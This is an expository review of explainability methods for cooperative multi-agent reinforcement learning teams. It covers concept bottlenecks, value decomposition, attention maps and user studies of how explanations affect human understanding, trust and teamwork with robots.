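Training rewards good play and penalizes wrong estimates. If two robots collide, a developer can compare their estimates and see which robot misjudged the other's position. A neural network still turns the estimates into actions, so the developer can't see how that step works.

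Researchers can partly uncover that step by overwriting an estimate and measuring how much reward the team loses. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes such tests in a cooking game with duplicate ingredients and tools on both sides of the kitchen. In one pair, one cook brought tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. Overwriting each cook's estimates about its partner made the reward collapse. The same change had no effect on another pair, whose cooks worked separately on opposite sides.

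The researchers then overwrote the first pair's estimates one at a time, and only the partner's orientation mattered. New cooks trained without orientation as a concept relied mainly on whether the partner was holding soup. A team that depends on one such signal may fail with a new partner that does the same job but faces a different way. To find lazy agents, they overwrote each cook's estimates about itself. In a pair where one cook never moved, this left the reward unchanged.

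These tests show whether an agent uses information about its partner, but agents can coordinate without using any. If two robots in a corridor always keep left, each gets through only because the other also keeps left. Neither needs to observe the other, so overwriting their estimates would change nothing and the test would classify them as independent. Similarly, a robot that always stands on a pressure plate, whatever it observes, would look lazy even while it held a door open for the team.

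A fall in reward can also mislead people about which agents rely on each other. In a game where the agents' interests partly conflicted, agent 1 was relying on agent 4. Overwriting agent 1's estimate of agent 4 made it run into agent 2, so the rewards of agents 1 and 2 changed together as if those two relied on each other.

A readable policy also depends on its list of concepts. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams of robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. Their "hard" policies use only the named concepts, while their "soft" policies also have an unnamed channel for other information. The researchers expect a policy to become less readable as this channel gets wider, but they didn't test that fully. The hard policies' concepts cover the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, whether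 that attacker is within range, and each attacker's position and orientation. None describes a teammate, so a defender can take its teammates into account only if its estimates of these concepts, such as which attacker to pursue, happen to reflect them.

An expert can correct a wrong estimate while the robots are running. Zabounidis and colleagues found this useful when they moved policies from simulation to real robots. The estimates may contain information beyond the quantities they are named for. If a distance should be 3, for example, the network could output 3.01 or 3.02 and encode other information in the difference. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) raises the possibility that such leakage would make a bottleneck obsolete.

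### Team values split into parts

Many training methods use value decomposition, which estimates the reward the team can expect from each joint action by combining a separate value for each agent. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) reviews the main versions. VDN adds the agents' values together. QMIX combines them more flexibly, but raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value. In both, if each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team gets the joint action with the highest estimated value.

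It is tempting to read an agent's part as its contribution. Suppose two robots can each dig or wait, and the team's values are as follows:

| Joint action | Team value | One split (robot 1 + robot 2) | Another split (robot 1 + robot 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dig | 10 | 6 + 4 | 1 + 9 |
| Only robot 1 digs | 7 | 6 + 1 | 1 + 6 |
| Only robot 2 digs | 6 | 2 + 4 | −3 + 9 |
| Both wait | 3 | 2 + 1 | −3 + 6 |

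The second split moves 5 points from robot 1 to robot 2 in every row. Both splits fit the team values exactly and lead to the same actions, so the team's reward can't be used to choose between them. When both robots dig, robot 1's part is 6 in the first split and 1 in the second. A person can still see how much a change of action is worth, since digging adds 4 to robot 1's part and 3 to robot 2's in both splits. A Shapley value requires knowing what the team would earn without one of the robots, which the table doesn't show because a robot that waits is still present.

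QMIX's parts need not add up to the team's value. For the corridor, no QMIX-style combination of parts can represent the values of all four joint actions. If robot 1's part is higher for left than for right, the team's value for left must be at least as high as for right, whichever side the partner keeps to. But left fails when the partner keeps right. The decomposition therefore can't represent the dependence on a teammate, which an explanation most needs to include.

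Ge and colleagues add 16 "cooperation concepts" to the network that combines the parts. Each concept has an active and an inactive version, and the network mixes the two according to how likely the concept is to be active. Ge and colleagues call the concepts supervised, but the training loss printed in the paper contains only the error in predicted reward, with no term that ties a concept to a word. In one StarCraft battle, a heatmap shows a high contribution for agent 5 early on and a strongly negative one after its health has reached zero. A dead agent can't act, so the negative value probably reflects the state of the battle, not anything the agent did.

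The researchers also describe how an expert could correct a concept, for instance by raising its probability from 0.1 to 1, but they report no experiment that does this. In a decentralized team, the correction wouldn't change what the agents do, because the combining network is used only during training and each agent then chooses actions using its own part of the model. A developer could see how the correction changes the estimated team value, but would have to train the team further to find out whether its coordination improves.

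### Attention and saliency maps

Some networks contain an attention layer, which gives each item in its input a weight and combines the items in those proportions. If the items are teammates, a display can show which teammate has the most weight at each moment. A saliency map highlights the parts of an observation that appear to have affected the output most. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced a decision. For a ground robot approaching the obstacle, either display might highlight the other ground robot, but neither would show what about the other robot mattered, or whether the first robot was moving towards it or keeping out of its way.

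The main objection to such displays is that a highlighted teammate may not have caused the action. Suppose an attention layer gives a weight of 0.9 to a teammate and 0.1 to an obstacle, but the signal it passes on has a size of 0.1 for the teammate and 5 for the obstacle. The teammate then adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the result and the obstacle adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the obstacle has the greater effect despite its lower weight. Later layers may reduce either effect. A map that tests one signal at a time can also miss a teammate that the robot detects by both camera and radio, because either signal alone is enough to detect it.

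The location of the attention layer also matters. If it belongs to a centralized critic, its weights show which agents mattered for estimating values during training. The agent acts without the critic and may not even be able to observe the teammate with the highest weight.

Developers can still use attention and saliency maps to choose what to test. They can move the highlighted teammate in a simulator, keep the rest of the observation the same, and check whether the robot's action changes. Concept bottlenecks make this test easier because the teammate's position has a name and a fixed place in the network.

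### What readability costs

Kazhdan and colleagues write that readable models typically lose flexibility and may therefore perform worse, while Grupen and colleagues claim to achieve interpretability "without sacrificing performance". The published figures seem to support both:

| Readable form | Reported performance | What remains hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, up to six tests deep, among neural teammates | At least 75% of the experts' performance in MAVIPER's tests | The purpose of each action |
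| Ranked arguments for three takers | Episodes 12% longer than the originals' (shorter is better) | Little, if the copies replace the originals |
| Concept bottleneck | About the same as standard policies | How the estimates lead to an action |
| Value decomposition with 16 concepts | Nearly 20% better average win rate than earlier methods on the hardest StarCraft maps | Each agent's whole policy |

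The forms in this table that lose no performance still use a neural network to choose the action. They restrict the policy less than a small tree does, and a person learns less from reading them. But the loss also depends on the task and the training method, since HYDRAVIPER's trees performed about as well as neural experts.

The 75% figure for MAVIPER comes from replacing one agent at a time with a tree. It doesn't measure how well a whole team of trees would do, which is a harder test because the teammates' mistakes add to each other.

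Zabounidis and colleagues report that their concept policies outperformed standard ones, but the concept policies also received an expert's labels during training. A fairer comparison would give a standard network, without a bottleneck, the additional task of predicting the same labels. This would show whether the improvement came from the readable structure or from the extra information.

MAVIPER's trees and the cooks' concept policies also choose each action based only on the current observation. A rescue robot that has to remember where it saw the fire would need more, such as features that record past events, and these features would make its tree larger.

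### Does a tree for each agent explain the team?

A reader can in principle work out what the team will do from the trees, but only by combining them. Two trees four tests deep have up to 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of leaves, and three trees six tests deep have up to 262,144, though many of these can't occur. In the game with three landmarks, a person would have to trace all three trees again for every new arrangement to see whether two agents would choose the same landmark.

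The two defenders are an easier case. Someone who reads only defender 1's tree might think that the defender neglects one of the targets. Comparing the two trees shows that each defender mostly attends to a different target, so the reader can predict that they will split up. For an observer, the sentence "Defender 1 covers target 2 and defender 2 covers target 1" could be enough, and a developer could check it against the trees.

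Neither tree shows why the targets are divided this way. Milani and colleagues trained one neural expert team and copied it in every run, so the division may come from that team. If an operator replaced defender 1 with a defender from another team, both defenders might go to the same target even though each followed its own tree exactly.

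## Whether observers understand more

Someone who compares two defenders' decision trees can in principle work out that the defenders will split up. To learn whether people actually draw such conclusions from explanations, researchers have to test them. They have used the word "understanding" for at least four different things:

- *Reading*: the person correctly takes in what the explanation contains, such as which robots removed the obstacle.
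- *Prediction*: the person can tell what the team will do in a situation that the explanation did not describe.
- *Reliance*: the person leaves the team alone when it is going to succeed and steps in when it isn't.
- *Feeling informed*: the person believes that the explanation was clear, complete or useful.

A person can understand an explanation, predict what the team will do, or feel well informed without doing the other two. For example, someone who fully understands a false explanation will predict the team's behaviour badly, but may still feel well informed.

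### Scores on multiple-choice questions

Much of the evidence on teams trained by reinforcement learning comes from studies by Boggess and colleagues. Each participant answered multiple-choice questions about simulated rescue robots, using both a new kind of explanation and an older or simpler one. The order of the explanations varied between participants. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers, and the studies used attention checks to detect random clicking.

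| Study | People | New explanation | Comparison | Correct with new | Correct with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, summaries | 116 | Task chart | Animation | 1.8 of 2 | 0.9 of 2 |
| 2022, answers | The same 116 | Filtered answer | Unfiltered answer | 5.2 of 6 | 2.3 of 6 |
| 2023, sequences | 88 | Reasons for every failure | Reason for the first failure | 3.1 of 4 | 0.6 of 4 |
| 2025, summaries | 20 | Likely plans with ordering rules | One graph per robot | 4.25 of 6 | 3.1 of 6 |

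In a further study in 2025, Boggess and colleagues gave 21 people answers with "must" and "may" conditions. These answers improved scores over answers merged from single-robot explanations by 2.16 standard deviations for "when" questions, 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what". By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect.

Most of these questions tested whether participants could read the explanation. In 2022, for example, Boggess and colleagues asked which robots are required to remove obstacle B and offered all seven combinations of three robots. Participants could find the answer in one column of the task chart. However, the chart shows which robots removed the obstacle in one likely run, and these may not be the robots required. They are the same for the obstacle, but a reader of the chart would think that the rescue requires the particular ground robot that went, although either ground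 robot could do it.

Some questions required a little prediction. In one, participants learned that two robots don't remove the obstacle in map 1 because neither detects it, and had to decide whether the robots remove it in map 2. If both robots detect it there, "yes" is the natural answer, but it goes beyond the explanation, because detecting the obstacle may not be enough for the robots to remove it. If only one robot detects it, participants can't work out the answer from the explanation.

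### What the comparisons left out

In the 2022 study of answers, people given the older, unfiltered answers apparently learned almost nothing from them. They got an average of 2.3 of the six questions in a trial right. The printed "when" and "why not" questions had two options, and the "what" question had five actions plus "I don't know". If all six questions followed this pattern, someone guessing would get 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4 right on average.

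In the 2023 study, participants given the comparison explanations averaged 0.6 correct answers out of 4, which is worse than the 2 they would get by choosing "yes" or "no" at random. An example in the paper by Boggess and colleagues suggests why. It reuses the earlier plan, which put the tasks in the wrong order and had robot I rescue the victim alone, but the comparison explanation covers only the order. Participants then have to say whether a new plan is feasible when it corrects the order but still has robot I rescue the victim alone. The right answer is "no", but someone who had read the comparison explanation carefully could reasonably answer "yes" or "not sure". The researchers note that participants could not answer correctly without the missing half of the explanation.

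Half of the proposed plans in that study had only one fault, which the comparison should have covered. The average of 0.6 suggests that the comparison often failed on these plans too, perhaps because it did not always identify how many robots a task needs.

The 2025 study of answers had a similar imbalance. "Maybe" was one of the options, and "what" questions required participants to select every task that could come next. The new explanations listed uncertain conditions and tasks separately, while the comparison explanations listed none, so their readers had no grounds for choosing "maybe" and could not know about a task that might or might not follow.

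These three comparisons show that people answer badly when an explanation lacks the answer. They provide little evidence about whether the new explanations would work better than another method that contained the same facts. A stricter test would add those facts to the old explanation, for example with the sentence "Rescuing the victim takes two robots."

The two studies of summaries made fairer comparisons. In the 2022 study, the animation showed the same likely run as the chart, so viewers could see which robots met at the obstacle, although they had to remember it. Charts still doubled the score, which is decent evidence that presentation matters. In the 2025 study, the comparison showed each robot's possible task sequences in a separate graph, with the most likely one highlighted. Much of the information was available but spread over these graphs, and the gain was the smallest in the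 table, from 52% to 71% correct. Some of that gain may come from layout, because the new summaries used a table and written rules while the comparison used flowcharts. The highlighting could also mislead people about the team, since each robot's most likely sequence may not be part of the most likely joint plan.

There is still a good case for these designs. Few methods for explaining cooperative teams existed, so a developer who needed one would probably have adapted a single-agent method, as the researchers did. If that method leaves out partners, this is a real defect, and people in the studies gave fewer correct answers because of it. Having everyone use both methods removes differences in ability between groups. In 2023 both explanations also appeared in the same interface, which rules out layout as the cause. People who can't read an explanation correctly won't be able to predict anything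 with it, so a reading test is a sensible place to start.

### How solid the scores are

Boggess and colleagues' 2022 statistics appear to contain an error. A paired t-test, which compares each person's two scores, has 115 degrees of freedom for 116 people, but they report 462 for the summaries and 1,390 for the queries. The participants gave 116 × 4 = 464 answers about summaries and 116 × 12 = 1,392 about queries, so both figures equal the number of answers minus two. That is the formula for comparing two separate groups, which suggests that the test treated every answer as if it came from a different person. A person who misunderstands one question is more likely to misunderstand the next, so treating the answers as independent can exaggerate the evidence.

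The conclusion survives a correction. Assume that the printed standard deviations, 0.6 for charts and 0.4 for animations, describe people's scores. The least favourable case is that those who did best with charts did worst with animations. The standard deviation of the differences would then be 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, which gives

$$t = \frac{1.8 - 0.9}{1.0 / \sqrt{116}} \approx 9.7$$

The same calculation for filtered answers gives about 11.6, and anything above roughly 2 would be significant. In 2023 and 2025 the degrees of freedom are the number of people minus one, as they should be.

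The small number of questions is a more serious weakness, and recruiting more people wouldn't fix it. All 116 participants answered the same four questions about summaries, so one confusing animation could account for a good part of the gap.

The average may also hide people who understood very little. The filtered answers had a mean of 5.2 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 1.7, which is large for scores so close to the maximum. If 80% of people got all six right and 20% got only two right, the mean would be 5.2 and the standard deviation 1.6. The real distribution may differ, but if one operator in five did misread the method, it would need more work before anyone used it in a rescue.

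Boggess and colleagues recruited participants through university mailing lists. In 2022, 107 of the 116 were under 35, and the average age in the later studies was between 22 and 24. Professional operators might well gain less from the same explanations, because someone who already knows that the obstacle takes two ground robots can answer the printed question about it without looking at a chart.

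The missions were also small. The 2022 maps measured 3 × 6 and 6 × 6 cells, and the 2025 study of answers used four robots and four tasks. No participant had to interpret an answer like the warehouse one, which had 153 uncertain conditions.

### Predicting what the summary leaves out

A harder test is to ask people about situations the explanation doesn't show. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) did this with single agents in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They showed each of 147 people recruited online some of an agent's actions, then asked what the agent would do in nine other states. One agent chose drug treatments in an HIV simulator, and the other moved around a grid of coloured tiles.

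The researchers built the summaries in two ways. One assumed that people would copy the action from the most similar state they had seen. The other assumed that they would work out what the agent was trying to achieve and then plan as it would. For each kind of summary, a matching algorithm made the same predictions as a benchmark:

| | HIV treatment | Coloured tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 20% |
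| People | 33–45% | 37–38% |
| Matching algorithm | 67–78% | 78–100% |

The people did better than chance but much worse than the algorithms, although both had the same examples. A summary can therefore contain enough information to predict an agent's behaviour without enabling a person to predict it.

Part of the difficulty was how people reasoned. In the HIV task, 78% of participants described looking for similar cases. Participants scored 45% with the summary built for copying and 33% with the one built for inferring goals. On the coloured tiles, the 20 people who described working out the agent's goal averaged 66%, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the instructions stated that it navigated only by colour.

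Individual accuracy at this level would rarely be enough to predict what a whole team will do. Someone who predicts each of three robots correctly 45% of the time, with independent errors, gets all three right only about 9% of the time. One fact about coordination might help more than a better description of each robot. For example, someone who knows that two robots never take the same task can use a correct prediction about one to rule out that task for the other.

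Zhang and colleagues report a more encouraging result for explanations that a language model generates from a decision-tree path. Participants predicted an agent's future actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them as helpful for making predictions as a human expert's explanations. But the medic and engineer in the rescue task followed hand-written policies rather than learned ones, and people can predict one robot's next action without understanding how the two coordinate.

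A direct test for a learned team would place the robots in new starting positions, ask people to predict which robot will do what, and then run the trained policies to score the predictions. This would also expose unfaithful explanations. When the explanation itself contains the answer, a participant can get full marks by repeating a false claim about the team.

### Ratings that do not follow the scores

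Boggess and colleagues also measured whether participants felt informed, by asking how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, with statements about seven qualities of the explanations: understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, actionability, reliability and trust.

In the 2022 study, the charts doubled the number of correct answers, but participants rated them significantly higher than animations only for completeness, not for understanding, reliability or trust. The researchers suggest that people liked watching the robots move. When Admoni and colleagues compared text with video clips, they also found that participants' preferences did not match their performance.

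The 2023 ratings are more worrying. Participants answered an average of 0.6 of 4 questions correctly with the comparison and 3.1 with the other explanation, but they did not rate the comparison significantly less complete or less informative about how far to trust the robots. As Boggess and colleagues point out, participants did not know how many faults each plan had, so an explanation of one fault would look complete to them.

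Four of the seven ratings in that study improved, but only slightly. The improvements in understanding and detail each had a test statistic of Z = −1.6, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11 and would not normally count as significant.

In 2025 the new summaries again improved only the completeness rating. The researchers had told participants their scores before asking for ratings, so this difference may partly reflect their satisfaction with those scores. But a study of 20 people would usually miss a difference smaller than about two thirds of a standard deviation, so the other ratings may also have differed. The filtered answers of 2022 and the "must" and "may" answers of 2025 improved all seven ratings. People do sometimes notice that an explanation is better, especially, it seems, when they would otherwise have to guess.

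Wai and colleagues relied on ratings alone to find out what people made of MEASE, their scripts of recurring moves. Each of 31 participants watched ten StarCraft episodes, first without an explanation and then with one. They rated six statements on a five-point scale:

| Scenario | Clarity (median) | Usefulness (median) | Satisfaction (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tanks, one target | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
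| Four tanks, eight points on a larger map | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

These ratings are favourable, and they did not fall in the longer mission. People don't mind reading these explanations, which matters because an operator will probably ignore an explanation they find tiresome. But participants did not have to answer any questions about the tanks, and they had no rival explanation to rate. They had also watched each episode once before the explanation appeared, so the second viewing may have been clearer even without it.

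One of the six statements was "The explanation provided contains accurate information." Viewers could compare the script with the moves on screen, but they could not check whether it described what the trained policy usually does. Another reason to discount these ratings is that Zhang and colleagues observed in their own studies that laypeople struggle to spot invented facts in explanations. Running the script as a strategy, as Wai and colleagues did separately, gives much better evidence of accuracy.

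### Knowing when to step in

Supervisors have to decide whether to let a team of agents continue. None of the multiple-choice questions required participants to make that decision, and trust ratings are a poor substitute because more trust is an improvement only if the team is trustworthy.

Suppose a team would succeed in 80 of 100 missions and fail in 20. One operator trusts the team and lets 95 missions continue, including 17 that fail. A more sceptical operator lets 80 continue, including 8 that fail. The sceptical operator interrupts 8 missions that would have succeeded, compared with 2 for the trusting operator, but also prevents 9 more failures. An explanation that made the sceptical operator think and act like the trusting one would raise the trust rating, but it would also increase the number of failed missions from 8 to 17.

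Researchers still often treat higher trust as a success. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) lists higher trust among the hypotheses for a randomized trial with 70 people. Of these, 37 received explanations of a single agent and 33 did not. Other hypotheses are more useful for supervision, such as that explanations help people find the cause of an agent's failure and reduce the mental effort of doing so. The participants were aged 19 to 73, a more varied group than students recruited through a mailing list.

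*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) studies how a human operator decides to stop a single agent, which the operator can do whenever they expect it to perform badly. There may be no time to explain each state while the agent is running, so the researchers concentrate on explanations of the overall policy that the operator can study beforehand. They also cite earlier experiments in which people used an AI system better once they had an accurate idea of its errors, and others in which explanations of its recommendations did not always help.

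Stopping one robot in a team can leave its partner waiting at an obstacle. The operator therefore has to predict what the other robots will do after an intervention, and an explanation of the team's normal behaviour may not cover that.

Time and effort also matter when the operator has to decide quickly. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes counting faster completion as better when performance is equal. In their 2025 studies, Boggess and colleagues found that people took about as long with the new summaries as with the old ones, and that adding uncertain conditions to answers did not slow them down. Those participants had only a questionnaire to attend to. An operator in the field might read the same answer just as quickly but miss something on another screen while reading it.

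The task charts are limited as a guide to when to rely on the team, because they show only paths on which it completes every task. A team that fails in half its missions could have the same chart as a team that never fails. An operator could therefore understand the chart perfectly, and rate it highly, without learning when to step in.

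## Explanations for a person who works in the team

A human teammate affects the robots throughout a mission, because the robots observe and respond to the person's moves. An operator's understanding of the robots makes no difference to their behaviour until the operator interrupts the mission. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this kind of cooperation from oversight, where people watch or instruct the agents, and from support, where agents assist with a person's task. It describes explanations for all three as underdeveloped.

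### When an explanation changes what it describes

Suppose a person and a robot have two tasks, one on the left and one on the right. Each task needs one worker, so they succeed only if they split up. In past missions the robot took the left task 80% of the time. A person who doesn't know this and picks a side at random succeeds half the time. A person who has read "The robot usually takes the left task" always goes right and succeeds 80% of the time. If the robot announces "I take the left task" at the start and keeps to it, the person can take the other task and they always succeed.

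Suppose the robot reconsiders at every step. It announces the left task and the person sets off to the right, but then the robot switches to the right task as well, so nobody does the left one. If the robot abandons its announced choice in a fraction $q$ of missions, a person who relies on the announcement succeeds with probability $1 - q$. Relying on it is better than guessing if $q$ is below 0.5, but better than knowing the robot's habit only if $q$ is below 0.2. If the person could choose correctly 95% of the time just by watching the robot, the announcement would help only if $q$ were below 0.05.

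An explanation can also become false because the person reads it. Suppose the robot's policy is to take whichever task the person leaves. In every recorded mission the person took the right task, so "The robot takes the left task" is an accurate summary. A new teammate reads it, decides to spare the robot the trip, and goes left. The robot then goes right. In symbols, if $e$ is the explanation and $h$ is what the robot has observed, including the person's moves, the probability that the robot takes action $a_R$ is

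$$\Pr(a_R \mid e) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid e)\,\pi_R(a_R \mid h)$$

The explanation does not change the robot's policy $\pi_R$, but it affects what the person does and therefore how often each history $h$ occurs. "The robot takes the task you leave" stays true because it describes the policy, whereas "The robot takes the task on the left" is a forecast that holds only while people behave as they did in the recordings. In this example a false forecast does no harm, because the robot adapts and both tasks get done.

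Some trained agents can't adapt to a human teammate's plan. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a person and a publicly available trained agent playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The person tried to pass onions across the central counter, which saves walking. The agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time, and the pair scored 0. When the person gave up this plan and both cooks carried their own ingredients around the kitchen, they scored 40. An explanation that encourages a person to try a better plan could therefore make the team perform worse if that plan didn't come up in the agent's training.

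In *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2017) had a learning agent announce where its simulated rocket was heading by reusing its trainer's instructions. The announcements helped participants predict the rocket's landing spot in one episode but misled them in another.

### Explaining one of several strategies

A robot can also propose a way to share the work before the task begins. Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this in a maze with two jewels behind doors. A door stays open only while someone stands on its button, so one partner must hold it open while the other collects the jewel. Each partner can collect only one jewel. Either jewel can come first and either partner can take it, so there are four possible strategies. All four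 work, but only if both partners follow the same one.

The method builds its explanations in four steps:

1. **Collect runs.** For the maze, the researchers used recordings of pairs of people. Co-GAIL, a model trained to imitate those pairs, had already given each run a list of numbers that represents its strategy.
2. **Group the runs.** A clustering algorithm puts runs with similar numbers together, and each cluster counts as one strategy.
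3. **Find landmark states.** These are situations that every run in a cluster passes through, such as "the person is on the upper button and the robot has the upper jewel".
4. **Add text.** The researchers described the game's rules and each pair of consecutive landmarks in words. ChatGPT then summarized in fewer than 15 words what happened between them.

The third step extends the landmarks of *TLdR*, which must occur in every run of a single agent's policy, to the separate strategies of a team. A landmark doesn't have to be unique to its strategy, and all the maze strategies end with both partners at the exits. To choose the first picture, Pandya and colleagues therefore look for states in which the strategies are about to diverge. They compare the action probabilities $\pi(\cdot \mid s, z_i)$ under each pair of the $k$ strategies and look for states $s$ where the average difference exceeds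 a threshold $t$:

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, z_i)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s, z_j)\big) > t$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose that in some state the robot goes up with probability 0.9 under one of two strategies and 0.1 under the other, and otherwise goes down. The average $D_{\text{KL}}$ is then about 0.88. If the probabilities were the same under both strategies, it would be 0. States with a high average tend to come just before the partners commit to a strategy, when a person most needs to know which one the robot will follow.

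### What the strategy explanations achieved

Pandya and colleagues recruited 49 people aged 18 to 70 and had usable data from 43 in each of two tasks. In the second task, participants had to cross a space shared with two robots without colliding. Each participant received one of four treatments: landmark pictures with text, a video that paused for 10 seconds at each landmark and showed the text, a plain video, or no explanation. They played one game after the first explanation, then went through the other strategies, and finally played with a new robot that chose a strategy at random without announcing it.

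| Measure | Maze | Shared space |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the first game | Shorter than without explanation for both landmark versions, but not for plain video | Shorter for all three explanations |
| Rating of how fluently the team worked | No significant difference | Higher for all three explanations |
| Following the robot's suggested strategy | More often with landmark pictures than with plain video | No significant difference |
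| Number of different strategies tried | Higher than without explanation for both landmark versions | Higher for all three explanations |
| Time to finish with the new robot | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The type of explanation accounted for 25% of the variation in first-game times in the maze and 67% in the shared space. Without explanations, participants in the maze tended to repeat their first strategy, so the explanations changed how the teams played as well as their speed.

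These results come from small groups, with only seven or eight people in the condition without explanations. The researchers removed outliers, and the printed degrees of freedom imply that the analysis of first-game times in the shared space included 34 of the 43 people. An unusually slow game may be one in which coordination failed, so removing such games could hide part of what the study was meant to measure. The plain videos also had no text, so the study can't separate the effect of landmarks from that of a written description. The study measured how long the game took, apparently excluding the time people spent on the explanation.

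The lack of improvement with the new robot is unsurprising, because by then everyone had practised the task several times, including the people who had received no explanations. The new robot also did not explain its strategy, so participants had to work it out by watching.

Participants did not play with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In a pilot of the maze, the researchers used Co-GAIL as the partner, but for one strategy it finished the game with only 25% of participants. They replaced it with a planner for each strategy that moved the robot from landmark to landmark and estimated which landmark the person was heading for first. For example, if two landmarks start out equally likely, and each of the person's first two steps is four times as likely if they are heading for one as for the other, the estimate for that landmark rises from 50% to 80% and then to 94%. The robot then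 followed the person's strategy even if it had suggested another, so its explanation was a proposal rather than a forecast. In the shared space, the robots' strategies came from a program that solves multi-player games, and the robots did not try to infer the person's strategy.

Pandya and colleagues define their method for any multi-agent planner and list reinforcement learning as one way to obtain the joint policy. The clusters, pictures and text could come from recorded runs of a learned team. The study doesn't show that a learned policy would keep to the strategy in the pictures, or switch smoothly if the person chose another strategy.

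### Novices and experts in Minecraft

The main evidence on robots that explain themselves throughout a task comes from *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022). "Ad hoc" means that the partners have not worked together before. A person and a software robot had to build a house of 89 objects in the video game Minecraft. The robot could gather and craft materials, but only the person could build. The robot followed small decision trees, rather than a learned policy, which the researchers had designed by hand and adjusted in a pilot with 30 people.

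In the first of two experiments, 48 people watched games that stopped every two minutes for questions. They saw either no explanation, a short phrase about what the robot was doing, or the robot's decision tree with the active branch highlighted. Both explanations helped people understand the robot's current decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built it alone, though even the novices had at least 20 hours' experience of the game. Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation, but the decision tree did not make them faster. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about their actions as well as its policy.

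The tree was the best explanation for people who could stop and think about it, but it didn't speed up those who had to build at the same time. Paleja and colleagues suggest that explanations distracted the experts, who could already anticipate a robot designed to be helpful. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and the researchers divided the participants only after noticing two clusters in the building times. Participants still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better partner than the one without explanations.

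### Learned partners in Overcooked

Three studies used the game Overcooked to test explanations of partners trained by reinforcement learning, with differing results. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to predict an agent's next three actions and drew them as arrows and icons on the kitchen floor. This shows what the agent is about to do, but not why. The 87 participants saw these predictions, random ones or none, and each played ten games. Those who saw real predictions earned significantly higher rewards in four of the five kitchens and felt better able to anticipate the agent. Random predictions did not help, so the display alone doesn't explain the gain. However, the overall statistical tests treated games played by the same person as independent. The 2022 tests by Boggess and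 colleagues apparently treated answers from the same person that way too.

The fifth kitchen had an obvious division of labour, with one cook filling the pots and the other serving. Most teams found it without help, and the predictions made no significant difference.

The games ran at five steps per second, so three actions cover only 0.6 seconds. That is enough to avoid blocking someone's way and leaves little time for the prediction to become outdated. Even so, the predictions were usually less accurate when the agent played with people than with other trained agents:

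| Kitchen | Agent trained with copies of itself: with agents / with people | Agent trained with varied partners: with agents / with people |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 79.4% / 82.3% | 89.5% / 86.6% |
| Double Rings | 70.9% / 61.8% | 87.6% / 78.3% |
| Double Counters | 73.7% / 65.8% | 85.4% / 76.5% |
| Matrix | 76.1% / 60.4% | 76.8% / 77.0% |
| Clear Division | 73.4% / 77.9% | 91.4% / 83.1% |

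Accuracy fell in seven of the ten cases, although Wang and colleagues count eight. They point out that the agent's actions depend on its partner's, and that people behave more variably than trained agents. Some of the fall could also come from people reacting to the predictions. The researchers could test this by comparing accuracy between participants who saw the predictions and those who didn't.

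Paleja and colleagues (2024) trained partners whose policies were decision trees. Fifty people, ten per condition, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. Participants who could study the agent's tree between rounds did no better than those who played with the same agent without seeing its tree. Distraction can't explain this, because nobody had to read the tree during play. The trees had only two and three leaves, so people may have learned little from them that they couldn't see in the game.

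The third study, *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used a type of agent introduced in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025). One part of the policy, the manager, chooses a subtask such as "place onion in pot", and another part carries it out. The explanations gave the current subtask as text or speech, for example when the subtask changed or when the person was in the agent's way. Of the 38 participants, 14 received no explanations, 14 received text and 10 received speech.

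Teams with explanations averaged 114 points and teams without them averaged 125, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations that runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. A gain of 4 points is small, since each soup earns 20. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely for people like the participants, most of whom were experienced gamers, but the results don't establish whether explanations do harm.

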